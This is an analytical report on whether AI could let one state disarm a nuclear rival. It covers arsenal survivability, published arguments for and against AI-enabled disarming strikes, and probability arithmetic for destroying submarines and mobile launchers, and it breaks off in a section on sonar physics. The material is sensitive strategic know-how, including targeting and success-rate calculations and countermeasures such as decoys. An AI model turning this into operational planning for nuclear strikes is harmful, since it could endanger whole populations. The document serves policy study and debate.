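# Would AI Undermine Nuclear Retaliation? Submarines, Mobile Missiles and the Signs of a Decisive Advantage

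## How nuclear retaliation survives, and why it bears on AI strategy

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimated that the nine held about 9,745 warheads for potential use in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

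The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if part of the force would survive an enemy's attempt to destroy it. A second strike is a nuclear retaliation that a state carries out after absorbing an enemy's nuclear attack. If a government could destroy every weapon its rival owns, it would have no nuclear reply to fear, however large the rival's arsenal had been. If a few of the rival's missiles survived, the attacker would lose cities, since many modern warheads have yields of several hundred kilotons, against roughly 15 for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains by attacking first. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, and each side's restraint depends on its remaining exposed to the other. A state that escaped this vulnerability would also remove its rival's protection.

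Survivability is the likelihood that enough nuclear weapons, and the means to order their use, outlast a first strike. A submarine that never receives an order, or a missile that interceptors shoot down, adds little to deterrence. Strategists disagree about how much surviving force is enough. Some think that the prospect of losing a single large city would stop any sane leader. Others expect that a leader who believed war was coming anyway might accept a good deal of damage to avoid more. Even a force that could survive a first strike will not deter an enemy that believes otherwise.

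Counterforce attacks target an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. They can have either of two aims. A disarming strike leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return, while damage limitation only reduces the harm from retaliation. An attacker that destroys 90 of 100 missiles has greatly limited the damage but may still lose ten cities.

### Hardness, alert, hiding and movement

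Nuclear planners call the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers that deliver a force's warheads its "legs". Each leg survives in a different way.

A silo is an underground concrete launch tube that anyone with satellite pictures can find. To survive an attack, it must be hard enough that only a very close nuclear explosion will destroy the missile, and far enough from its neighbours that one warhead cannot destroy two silos. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest count of Chinese forces in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Nuclear Notebook series, reports that the silos in China's three new missile fields are roughly three kilometres apart. An attacker must therefore use at least one accurate warhead on each silo, including any that are empty.

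Keeping silo missiles on alert gives them further protection, because a government can then launch on warning, which means firing them after detecting an attack and before it lands, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time the government must detect the launch, decide that the signal is real, and send the order. Nobody can recall a missile fired on a false alarm. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), Russia keeps the strategic missiles in its silos and aboard its submarines ready to launch within minutes. The Pentagon believes that China is moving the same way, but Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, since new silos and early-warning satellites would also suit a force meant to disperse and fire quickly during a crisis.

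Bombers survive by taking off or moving to an unexpected airfield, which makes them hard to hit. A parked bomber is about the easiest target in any nuclear arsenal. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent drones against five Russian air bases and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found from satellite images that most of the remaining Tu-95s then gathered at one base in Russia's far east, while the newer Tu-160s scattered. Russia does not normally load nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a surprise attack would catch them on the ground without nuclear weapons aboard.

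A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) survives by hiding. Its reactor lets it stay submerged for months, and because seawater quickly absorbs light and radio waves, a pursuer mostly has to listen for it. Its survival therefore depends on being quiet, and fleets differ widely in how quiet their submarines are. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that China's first Type 094 submarines were about a hundred times louder than the stealthiest Russian or American ones, though the later boats are probably quieter. Strategic anti-submarine warfare means finding and following an enemy's SSBNs and being able to destroy them. Western officials said privately in 2019 that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain were already trying to track China's boats.

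A navy that doubts its submarines' stealth can keep them in a bastion, a defended sea area near home, where its own ships and aircraft chase off pursuers. But staying there limits the targets their missiles can reach. China's JL-3 missile flies about 10,000 kilometres, not far enough to hit the continental United States from the South China Sea. To hit even the American northwest, a submarine would have to go north, probably to the Bohai Sea.

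Only submarines at sea are hidden, so the size of a fleet overstates how many an attacker must find. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed all six of China's SSBNs in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard.

Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire a ballistic missile and survive by moving and hiding. Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, considers submerged submarines harder to find than mobile land missiles, and says fixed ICBMs are vulnerable because an enemy generally knows where they are. The launchers' survival depends heavily on having enough warning to disperse. In peacetime they sit in garages at known bases, and analysts estimate their numbers partly by counting the garages in satellite photographs. Once dispersed, they can use forests, tunnels, camouflage and distance to hide. Russia has deployed a laser system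 called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions, possibly to blind spy satellites while the launchers manoeuvre.

China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so crews would have to receive and fit them before they could retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues expect that rising tension would give crews time to do this. They also judge that even a large nuclear adversary could not stop some Chinese missiles from surviving, because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. They give no calculation to support this judgement. To undermine China's ability to retaliate, better sensors and faster analysis would have to make it wrong.

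### Who depends on which leg

| State | SSBNs | Mobile ICBM launchers | Where the warheads sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 0 | About 1,770 deployed: 970 on submarines, 400 on silo missiles, 300 at bomber bases, 100 bombs in Europe |
| Russia | 13 | 198 | About 1,796 deployed: 892 on land missiles, 704 on submarines, 200 at bomber bases |
| China | 6 | 132 | 601 assigned, mostly in storage: 509 to land missiles, 72 to submarines, 20 to bombers |
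| United Kingdom | 4 | 0 | About 225, all for submarines |
| France | 4 | 0 | About 290, for submarines and aircraft |

The United States has long operated 14 Ohio-class SSBNs, and Kristensen and Korda note that delays to their replacements will force the US Navy to extend the lives of up to five of them. In 2024, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated that about 970 of some 1,770 deployed American warheads, or 55 per cent, were on submarines. The total number deployed had not changed by 2026, judging by an estimate cited for comparison in the Congressional Research Service briefing *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. America has no mobile land missiles, so its land-based force relies entirely on hardened silos and readiness to launch quickly.

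About 70 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads are on launchers built to hide, divided between mobile missiles on land and submarines. The table in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 180 mobile launchers for the Yars missile, 18 for the older Topol-M, and 13 submarines. *Current status*, a separate tally by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, gives the same figures, but the Congressional Research Service counts 12 submarines. At three warheads for each Yars and one for each Topol-M, the mobile launchers hold 558 of the 892 warheads deployed on land. The submarines hold another 704. The share actually hidden on any given day is smaller, since some submarines are in port and some launchers are in their garages.

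China relies more on land-based missiles than on submarines. The table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 132 mobile ICBM launchers, 104 for the DF-31A and DF-31AG and 28 for the larger DF-41. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, which has a range of 4,000 kilometres and can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues assume that a third of these launchers have a nuclear role. Together the mobile missiles account for 288 of the 601 warheads assigned to Chinese forces, and the submarines for 72. The silo share is growing because China has been building some 350 new silos, partly to protect its ability to retaliate.

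Britain is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to rely on a single delivery system of its own, a fleet of four SSBNs, according to the UK government's August 2026 public guide, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. (Britain's new F-35A aircraft may one day carry American nuclear bombs, but these would stay under American control.) Policy requires one submarine to be on patrol at all times, according to *Arsenal and Missile Types* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, describes this posture as ensuring a secure second strike. It may, but in the worst case British retaliation would depend on one submarine remaining undetected.

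France relies on four SSBNs, based at Île Longue in Brittany, for its second strike. It also has nuclear-armed aircraft, which President Macron said in March 2026 could deploy temporarily to allied countries, as Newsday reported. Forces News (2026) put the French stockpile at an estimated 290 warheads. That figure will be harder to update, since Macron announced in the same speech that France would increase its stockpile and, as Sorrentino (2026) reported, stop publishing the numbers.

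A technology that could find submarines throughout the oceans would therefore threaten Britain first, then France and the United States. One that could track missile-carrying trucks across a continent would threaten China and Russia but not the three Western arsenals.

### A decisive weapon or something like electricity

Nuclear-armed states already use AI in their own nuclear systems. Kristensen and Korda describe its assumed role as mainly support, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. The strategic argument is about one state using AI against another's ability to retaliate, by finding its submarines and launchers or by making strikes on them faster and more accurate. Some writers think this could end mutual vulnerability.

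Nuclear retaliation is a good test of how much AI changes relations between states because it lets a weaker state refuse a stronger one. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet no American president can treat the country as if it had no nuclear weapons. A large lead in industry or science does not remove that protection. If AI could remove it, AI would be a decisive weapon, and the first state to have it might be right to withhold it by restricting exports of advanced chips and guarding its best models even from friendly governments. Otherwise AI would be more like electricity, which also transformed armies. Every major power acquired electricity, and countries that sold generators and cables profited. In that case, spreading AI may bring the supplier revenue, goodwill and customers who are used to building on its systems.

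If a government mistakes a general-purpose technology for a decisive weapon and hoards it, the government gives up trade and gives its rivals reason to suspect that it is preparing an attack. If it makes the opposite mistake and sells a decisive weapon as an ordinary product, it may arm an enemy.

Governments will have to make decisions before the evidence is complete, and much of it will be secret. That has led to interest in threshold indicators, which are observations agreed in advance to count as evidence that a strategically important line has been crossed. The agreement has to come first because people who already expect a turning point can see one in almost any impressive demonstration, and because armed services, AI companies and rival governments all have reasons to exaggerate or play down what a system can do. The agreement also has to specify the line, because discussions of AI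 and nuclear weapons often mix up three claims that need different evidence.

The detection claim is that AI makes hidden forces easier to find. Evidence for it would include a program that picks out missile vehicles in radar images faster than human analysts, or software that separates a submarine's sound from shipping noise. Either could exist while most of these forces stayed hidden.

The disarming claim, that AI makes a disarming strike feasible, is much stronger, because the attacker has to locate nearly everything at about the same time, track it until the weapons arrive, and deal with the silos, the command system and whatever gets away. Suppose an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers, and that each attempt succeeded or failed independently. On average, 13 launchers would survive. At 99 per cent, the average falls to a little over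 one, but the chance of destroying all 132 is still only about one in four. In practice, the attempts would not be independent. An attacker who had broken into the network that reports every launcher's position might get them all, while one fooled by a new kind of decoy might miss dozens. Some launchers might also have no warhead. The attacker's confidence matters as much as the true odds, because the leader who orders the strike would be risking cities on an estimate that nobody can test in advance.

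The dominance claim is that AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to impose its will on all others. The ability to disarm one rival in a first strike would not be enough if other nuclear powers kept their forces, if the rival could restore its hiding places within a few years, or if the leading state proved unwilling to use that ability. A state might also become dominant by economic or political means, even if no state learned to find another's submarines.

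## The theoretical case that AI could disarm a nuclear rival

The claim that AI makes a disarming strike feasible reached AI policy mainly through people who write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Few of them are nuclear specialists. No single writer sets out every step, but taken together their argument goes like this:

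1. One state gains a large lead in AI over its nuclear-armed rivals.
2. It uses the lead to develop and build sensors and weapons much faster, or much more cheaply, than they can.
3. With these it can find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and intercept whatever the rival still manages to launch.
4. The rival cannot restore its ability to retaliate in time.
5. The leading state's government trusts the new capability enough to use it, or to make a believable threat to use it.
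6. The leading state can therefore impose its will on the rival.

Most of the disagreement is over whether the rival could restore its forces in time and whether any government would be confident enough to act.

### From a lead in AI to a disarmed rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and asks readers to imagine the military advances of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to nuclear missiles and stealth aircraft, happening in under ten years. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he expects superintelligent systems to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better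 sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. The Gulf War shows how badly a modern army can lose to one a generation ahead of it. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the claim that such a lead could disarm a nuclear state depends entirely on the sensors and drones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Wang, distinguishes two kinds of advantage that the Gulf War comparison blurs. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have upset the nuclear balance itself. The paper suggests several ways to get there: an ocean in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, elaborate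 machine-made deception, and missile defences that stop retaliation. It gives each about a sentence and doesn't estimate how hard any would be. It relies more on the general claim that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so the decisive weapon might be one nobody has thought of yet. That claim is hard to refute, and it gives governments no specific signs to look for.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, are less sure that AI could disarm a nuclear rival, and they argue that this question matters more than who wins the race. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner will not "rule the world". If AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. They suspect that nuclear arsenals may resist AI partly because the technology is so old. The first bombs contained no computing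 equipment, missiles can fly on 1950s electronics, and nobody can hack a weapon with no network connection. The systems that carry launch orders may be easier to attack.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a thought experiment in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class SSBNs would then make its first patrol when the science was already fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the boat's life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that very few measurements exist of how much AI speeds up science. Even a century of research might not produce a sensor that finds submarines, if seawater hides them for reasons that research cannot overcome.

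### Six requirements and what they would cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has worked out the argument in the most detail. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things that an attacker must all do. It must prevent launch on warning, by striking very quickly or by disabling the warning system. It must find and destroy the submarines and the mobile launchers, destroy every silo, and intercept the missiles that survive. Its leaders must also overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of governments to use nuclear weapons at all. During the Cold War, that reluctance came partly from the expectation that fallout would kill tens of millions of people.

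Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has kept these six out of reach. He measures it with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a state trying to shield itself from retaliation must spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the state building the shield would have a ten-to-one cost advantage.

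These figures are illustrative, and they assume a larger fall in costs than he forecasts. He expects AI-assisted research and engineering to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only makes the two sides' costs equal. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. Nearly all of this is desk work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on materials, components, technicians and some engineers. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall two- or threefold. To get a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut production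 costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

He answers that the price of a component also includes desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because makers test each design heavily and sell few units. This explains well why specialised space hardware is expensive, but it is less helpful for a weapon that a state would have to build in tens of thousands, since mass production already spreads the cost of design over many units and leaves materials and assembly as most of the price.

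With cheaper hardware, the attacker could launch a large constellation of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites, which take images at night and through cloud, and other satellites that probe the sea with lasers. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found, though cheaper hardware doesn't settle whether the physics allows satellites to detect submarines reliably. The radar satellites would also look for mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down surviving missiles. More accurate warheads with very low yields could destroy silos with little fallout. Pimpale thinks this might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, a number that governments have accepted in ordinary wars.

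In a longer treatment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he calls a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Most of a country's weapons then sit at known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, so the attacker has to find only a few submarines and hit everything else before the victim's leaders can react. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to develop a working capability, and considers only the United States and China able to attempt it.

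### Reasons for doubt

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2026) describe three ways a state could undermine a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons in a disarming strike. It could disable the networks that warn the rival's leaders of an attack and carry their order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to make retaliation fail. Sam Winter-Levy works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani worked on technology and national security at the White House. They were interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

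Skeptics accept that AI would help with each way of countering a rival's nuclear forces. A trained system could search satellite images and intercepted signals for mobile launchers much faster than analysts can, and narrowing down where the launchers might be would let the attacker use fewer warheads. AI could also combine faint signals from many undersea sensors to find submarines, or help a missile defence tell warheads from decoys. But skeptics object that the attacker needs all of this to work at the same time, with no chance to rehearse, against an opponent who is trying to stop it.

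Many of the rival's countermeasures are simple. Crews can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive faster. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy thinks a rival would not need equally advanced AI to do these things, so a state that is behind in AI may not be behind in hiding its forces. Destroying the rival's leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to bring about a retaliatory launch if its leaders were dead.

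*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even a superintelligence would have poor prospects of disarming a nuclear rival. A country can cut its launch systems off from outside networks, and drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might remain ready to fire.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI will help states deceive as well as detect. As Lonergan (2025) summarises his view in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, AI could act as a "fog of war machine", producing the opposite of perfect battlefield awareness and so allowing nuclear deterrence to hold.

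A program that detects mobile launchers learns what they look like from examples, and the state that owns the launchers controls many of those examples. It can parade vehicles that differ from the ones it would use in war, or build decoys with the same heat and radar signature as real launchers. It can also use AI to design decoys, by testing thousands of candidates against its own best detector and keeping those that fool it. The attacker cannot test its detector in the same way, because it does not know which of the objects it has found are real. The hider's advantage depends on its detector resembling the attacker's, so a state several years behind in AI might build decoys that fool only its own software.

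Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "fog of war machine", but they list it among the superweapons that could undermine deterrence. Both views can be right, because launcher crews can use deception to survive and an attacker can use it to hide its preparations or confuse the victim's warning system. Deception would protect the weapons that survive by hiding but endanger the silos, which rely on launch on warning.

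Geist also argues that some of the problems involved may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the number of targets that no realistic computer could finish it. Winter-Levy mentions this argument without fully endorsing it. Engineers often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable to solve exactly. An approximate answer is enough for routing delivery vans, but in a disarming strike it could mean missing a submarine.

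### Could a large lead outrun the countermeasures?

All these objections assume that the weaker state has time to respond. The most serious reply is that a large enough lead would leave it too little time. Winter-Levy himself describes the outcome as a race between how quickly AI progress becomes military advantage and how quickly threatened states adapt. If military advantage comes faster than adaptation, a nuclear force that was safe a year earlier becomes vulnerable for a time.

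Pimpale thinks the leader would win this race even against an alert opponent, because it would answer each countermeasure faster than the opponent could develop the next one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that first appeared on Substack, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It rates the odds of disarming a great power by attack alone as low, but argues that nuclear weapons give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI and forces. China has a domestic AI industry, so the essay concludes that the United States could "probably not" undermine its deterrent. Russia has almost none, and might gradually decline until nuclear weapons were its only source of influence. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier to overcome, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on others for trade.

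Pimpale's own estimates suggest that an attacker would struggle to finish before its lead ran out. He puts the present American lead over China at about seven months and the time needed to build the capability at two to five years, so the lead would end long before the satellites and interceptors were ready unless it grew. He thinks it could grow, because a better AI can help develop its successor and because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. Even a lead of one to three years, Aschenbrenner's figure, would be long enough only if the capability took no more than three years to build. Faster research would shorten the work, but Pimpale acknowledges that a project would still have to wait for people to run experiments, for factories and for rocket launches.

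Software advances are also harder to see than new hardware. If the United States suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals it already collects, China might not know, whereas a hundred thousand interceptors in orbit would be hard to miss. Winter-Levy therefore expects hidden breakthroughs in intelligence to create more dangerous windows than visible construction does. But software alone gives the attacker no shield against the missiles it fails to find. Pimpale suggests that a state could disguise orbital weapons as something innocent, such as a data centre in space, though a spy might reveal the scheme.

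An attacker also cannot coerce a rival with a capability the rival does not know about, so a secret capability is useful only if the attacker starts a nuclear war. Revealing it might frighten the rival into concessions, but the rival would immediately begin working on countermeasures.

Bureaucracy would also slow the leading state. Its armed forces would have to test new systems, rewrite plans and train people, which Winter-Levy thinks would take far longer than the technical breakthrough. A threatened state has its own bureaucracy, but putting launchers on the road or adding decoys is a much smaller job than preparing to strike every nuclear weapon in a country.

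### The arithmetic of destroying everything

The calculation for China's 132 mobile launchers applies to any number of targets. If an attacker destroys each of *n* targets with probability *p*, independently of the others, it destroys them all with probability *p*ⁿ, and an average of *n*(1 − *p*) survive.

Missile defence changes this formula. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and interceptors stop it with probability *d*. A launcher's warhead then gets through only if the strike misses the launcher and the defence fails to stop the warhead, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The chance that nothing gets through is [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes a defence that stops 90 per cent of warheads, far better than any that exists.

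| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers | Launchers surviving on average | Chance that no launcher's warhead gets through a 90% defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 99% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten of a rival's submarines, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of a hundred launchers. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each one. If the rival has both the submarines and the launchers, multiplying the two probabilities at 95 per cent per target gives about a one in 280 chance of destroying them all.

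The defence column shows why Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the scheme. For an attacker that destroys each launcher with 95 per cent probability, a shield that stops 90 per cent of warheads raises the chance of escaping untouched from almost zero to 61 per cent. Missile defence can make up for a few missed launchers but hardly at all for a missed submarine, which may fire dozens of warheads. If a submarine fires 50 at the same shield, five get through on average. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 50, the defence would have to stop each with a probability of 99.8 per cent.

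Today's American missile defence system has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Assuming the attacker sent no decoys, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead and about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11. Defence from orbit needs far more interceptors because most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors. If the number needed grew in proportion to the number of missiles, the 100,000 interceptors in Pimpale's plan could handle about 60 such missiles launched together from one area.

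Russia has 13 SSBNs and 198 mobile launchers, which carry about 1,260 warheads. If all of them were at sea or in the field, and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have about one chance in 50,000 of destroying them all. On average, about 63 warheads would survive. A missile defence that intercepted 90 per cent of those would leave about six.

All these figures assume independent attempts, but strikes that rely on the same satellites, algorithms and intelligence would tend to succeed or fail together. In a hypothetical attack on 100 launchers, there might be a 90 per cent chance that the attacker's system works as designed and destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that the rival has found a way to defeat it, so that it destroys only about half. The average success rate would still be about 95 per cent, and the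 average number of survivors about five, but the chance of destroying every launcher would be 81 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. The attacker would also face a one-in-ten chance that about 50 launchers survive.

Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike much more likely than the simple formula suggests, and makes failure much worse. The leader's main question is no longer how accurate each attack is, but whether the rival has a trick that would make many attacks fail together. Tests on the attacker's own ranges cannot answer that. They also cannot easily establish the high success rates, because engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon would believe it.

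Both sides can change the number of targets, *n*, which matters as much as the success rate against each one, *p*. When the rival's submarines are in port and its launchers are in their garages, *n* may be very small, which is why Pimpale's attack comes in peacetime. Britain has perhaps one submarine on patrol, so the chance of a successful strike against it could be simply *p*. A rival can raise *n* within days by putting its forces on alert. A disarming strike would therefore be much harder in a crisis, when a government might be desperate enough to order one, than in peacetime, when it would have no reason to.

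### What a partial advantage is worth

An attacker that cannot count on destroying a rival's whole nuclear arsenal may still expect to destroy most of it, and strategists have argued for decades about whether that is useful. Winter-Levy describes two camps. Most academics think the relative size of the two forces hardly matters once a rival can be sure of hitting some cities, so an AI able to destroy 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would change little. The other camp, whose view American policy has long reflected, supports damage limitation. Its members see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think a state that expects to lose only two can make more credible threats.

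Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have given the second camp much of its technical support. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled a surprise American attack on the Russian arsenal of the time and found that it would have a good chance of destroying every long-range weapon. They took this as evidence that technology and neglect can end mutual vulnerability. As Pimpale notes, the model made several optimistic assumptions. It also relied on surprise, which keeps the number of hidden targets low. In later work, they argued that better accuracy and remote sensing were making nuclear arsenals in general more vulnerable.

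*Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), by Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, argues that the United States should not try to keep an ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. It argues that China could afford to protect enough of its nuclear force to retaliate, and that an American effort to prevent this would add little to deterrence. The effort would also sour relations and make a crisis more dangerous, since each side would have reason to act early. Cheap AI engineering might change what China could afford, but the danger in a crisis would remain, and would grow if the American capability improved.

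Two statistical studies from 2013 used historical evidence to address the question, and their findings seem to contradict each other. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig examined crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. The state with more nuclear weapons achieved its aims a little over half the time, and its opponent about 15 per cent of the time. The relationship held after he allowed for conventional strength and for how states get into crises. Kroenig argues that a state expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run more risk of one, so it tends to outlast its opponent.

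Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states. After controlling for other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave no significant advantage. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for making demands because they are no use for seizing territory, and using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the state that did so. They think the weapons may still be good deterrents.

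The studies conflict less than they appear to. Kroenig compares nuclear states that have larger and smaller arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear states. A larger arsenal could help in a confrontation between two nuclear powers even if having nuclear weapons did not generally help states extract concessions. Kroenig's 52 observations come from about 20 crises, so a few disputed judgements about who won could change the result. The United States was often the superior side, and its other advantages may explain some of its successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann can count only threats that states actually made, so they may miss cases in which a weaker state gave way before anyone threatened it. They tried to correct for this, but statistical corrections for events that never happened are rarely conclusive.

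Neither study provides much evidence about the capability that worries writers on AI. Kroenig measures superiority by the number of warheads, and for most of the period the side with more still expected terrible retaliation. The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when no rival could retaliate in kind. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not use it to dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. He adds that overwhelming technological superiority did not bring victory over North Vietnam or the Taliban. The monopoly is the more relevant example, but the United States then had a small arsenal and had just finished fighting a world war. A more ruthless government with a stronger capability might behave differently.

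A state could also gain a great deal from AI without disabling its rivals' nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib observe that nuclear threats protect only what a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons, for example, did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state far ahead in AI might therefore win proxy wars and regional disputes.

A state might also make its nuclear threats more believable by giving up control over them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 members of the British parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that humans would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others that an automated system would. Automation raised the public's belief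 in the threat by over 13 percentage points. It made members of parliament 9 points more likely to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more credible. The scenario was hypothetical and the effects were modest, but Russia gained this leverage without being able to find British submarines.

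## What physics and modelling say about finding missile submarines

Finding a fleet of SSBNs in order to destroy it involves several tasks. The attacker must search, bringing a sensor within range of a boat whose position it does not know. It must detect the boat by picking its signal out of the background, then classify the signal as that of an SSBN and not a trawler, a whale or a decoy. It must localise the boat, fixing its position closely enough to aim a weapon, and track it, keeping that position up to date until an order to attack arrives, perhaps months later. The attacker must be tracking every boat at sea at the same time.

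Small failure rates compound across these tasks. If a navy succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each of detection, classification, localisation and tracking, and the four are independent, it has an 81 per cent chance of completing all four against one submarine and a 13 per cent chance of doing so against an entire fleet of ten. If AI made classification perfect and changed nothing else, those figures would rise only to 86 and 21 per cent.

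### What AI can change in the sonar equation

Sound can travel through seawater for hundreds of kilometres, so the main tool for hunting submarines is passive sonar, which picks up sound without emitting any. Engineers use a standard equation to work out whether a given sonar will detect a given submarine:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 multiplies a sound's power by ten and adding 6 multiplies it by about four.

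- SL, the source level, is the sound the submarine emits, as measured one metre away.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much that sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- NL, the noise level, is the background sound at the sonar from ships, waves, rain and animals.
- AG, the array gain, is what the sonar gains by combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones), which lets it favour sound from one direction.
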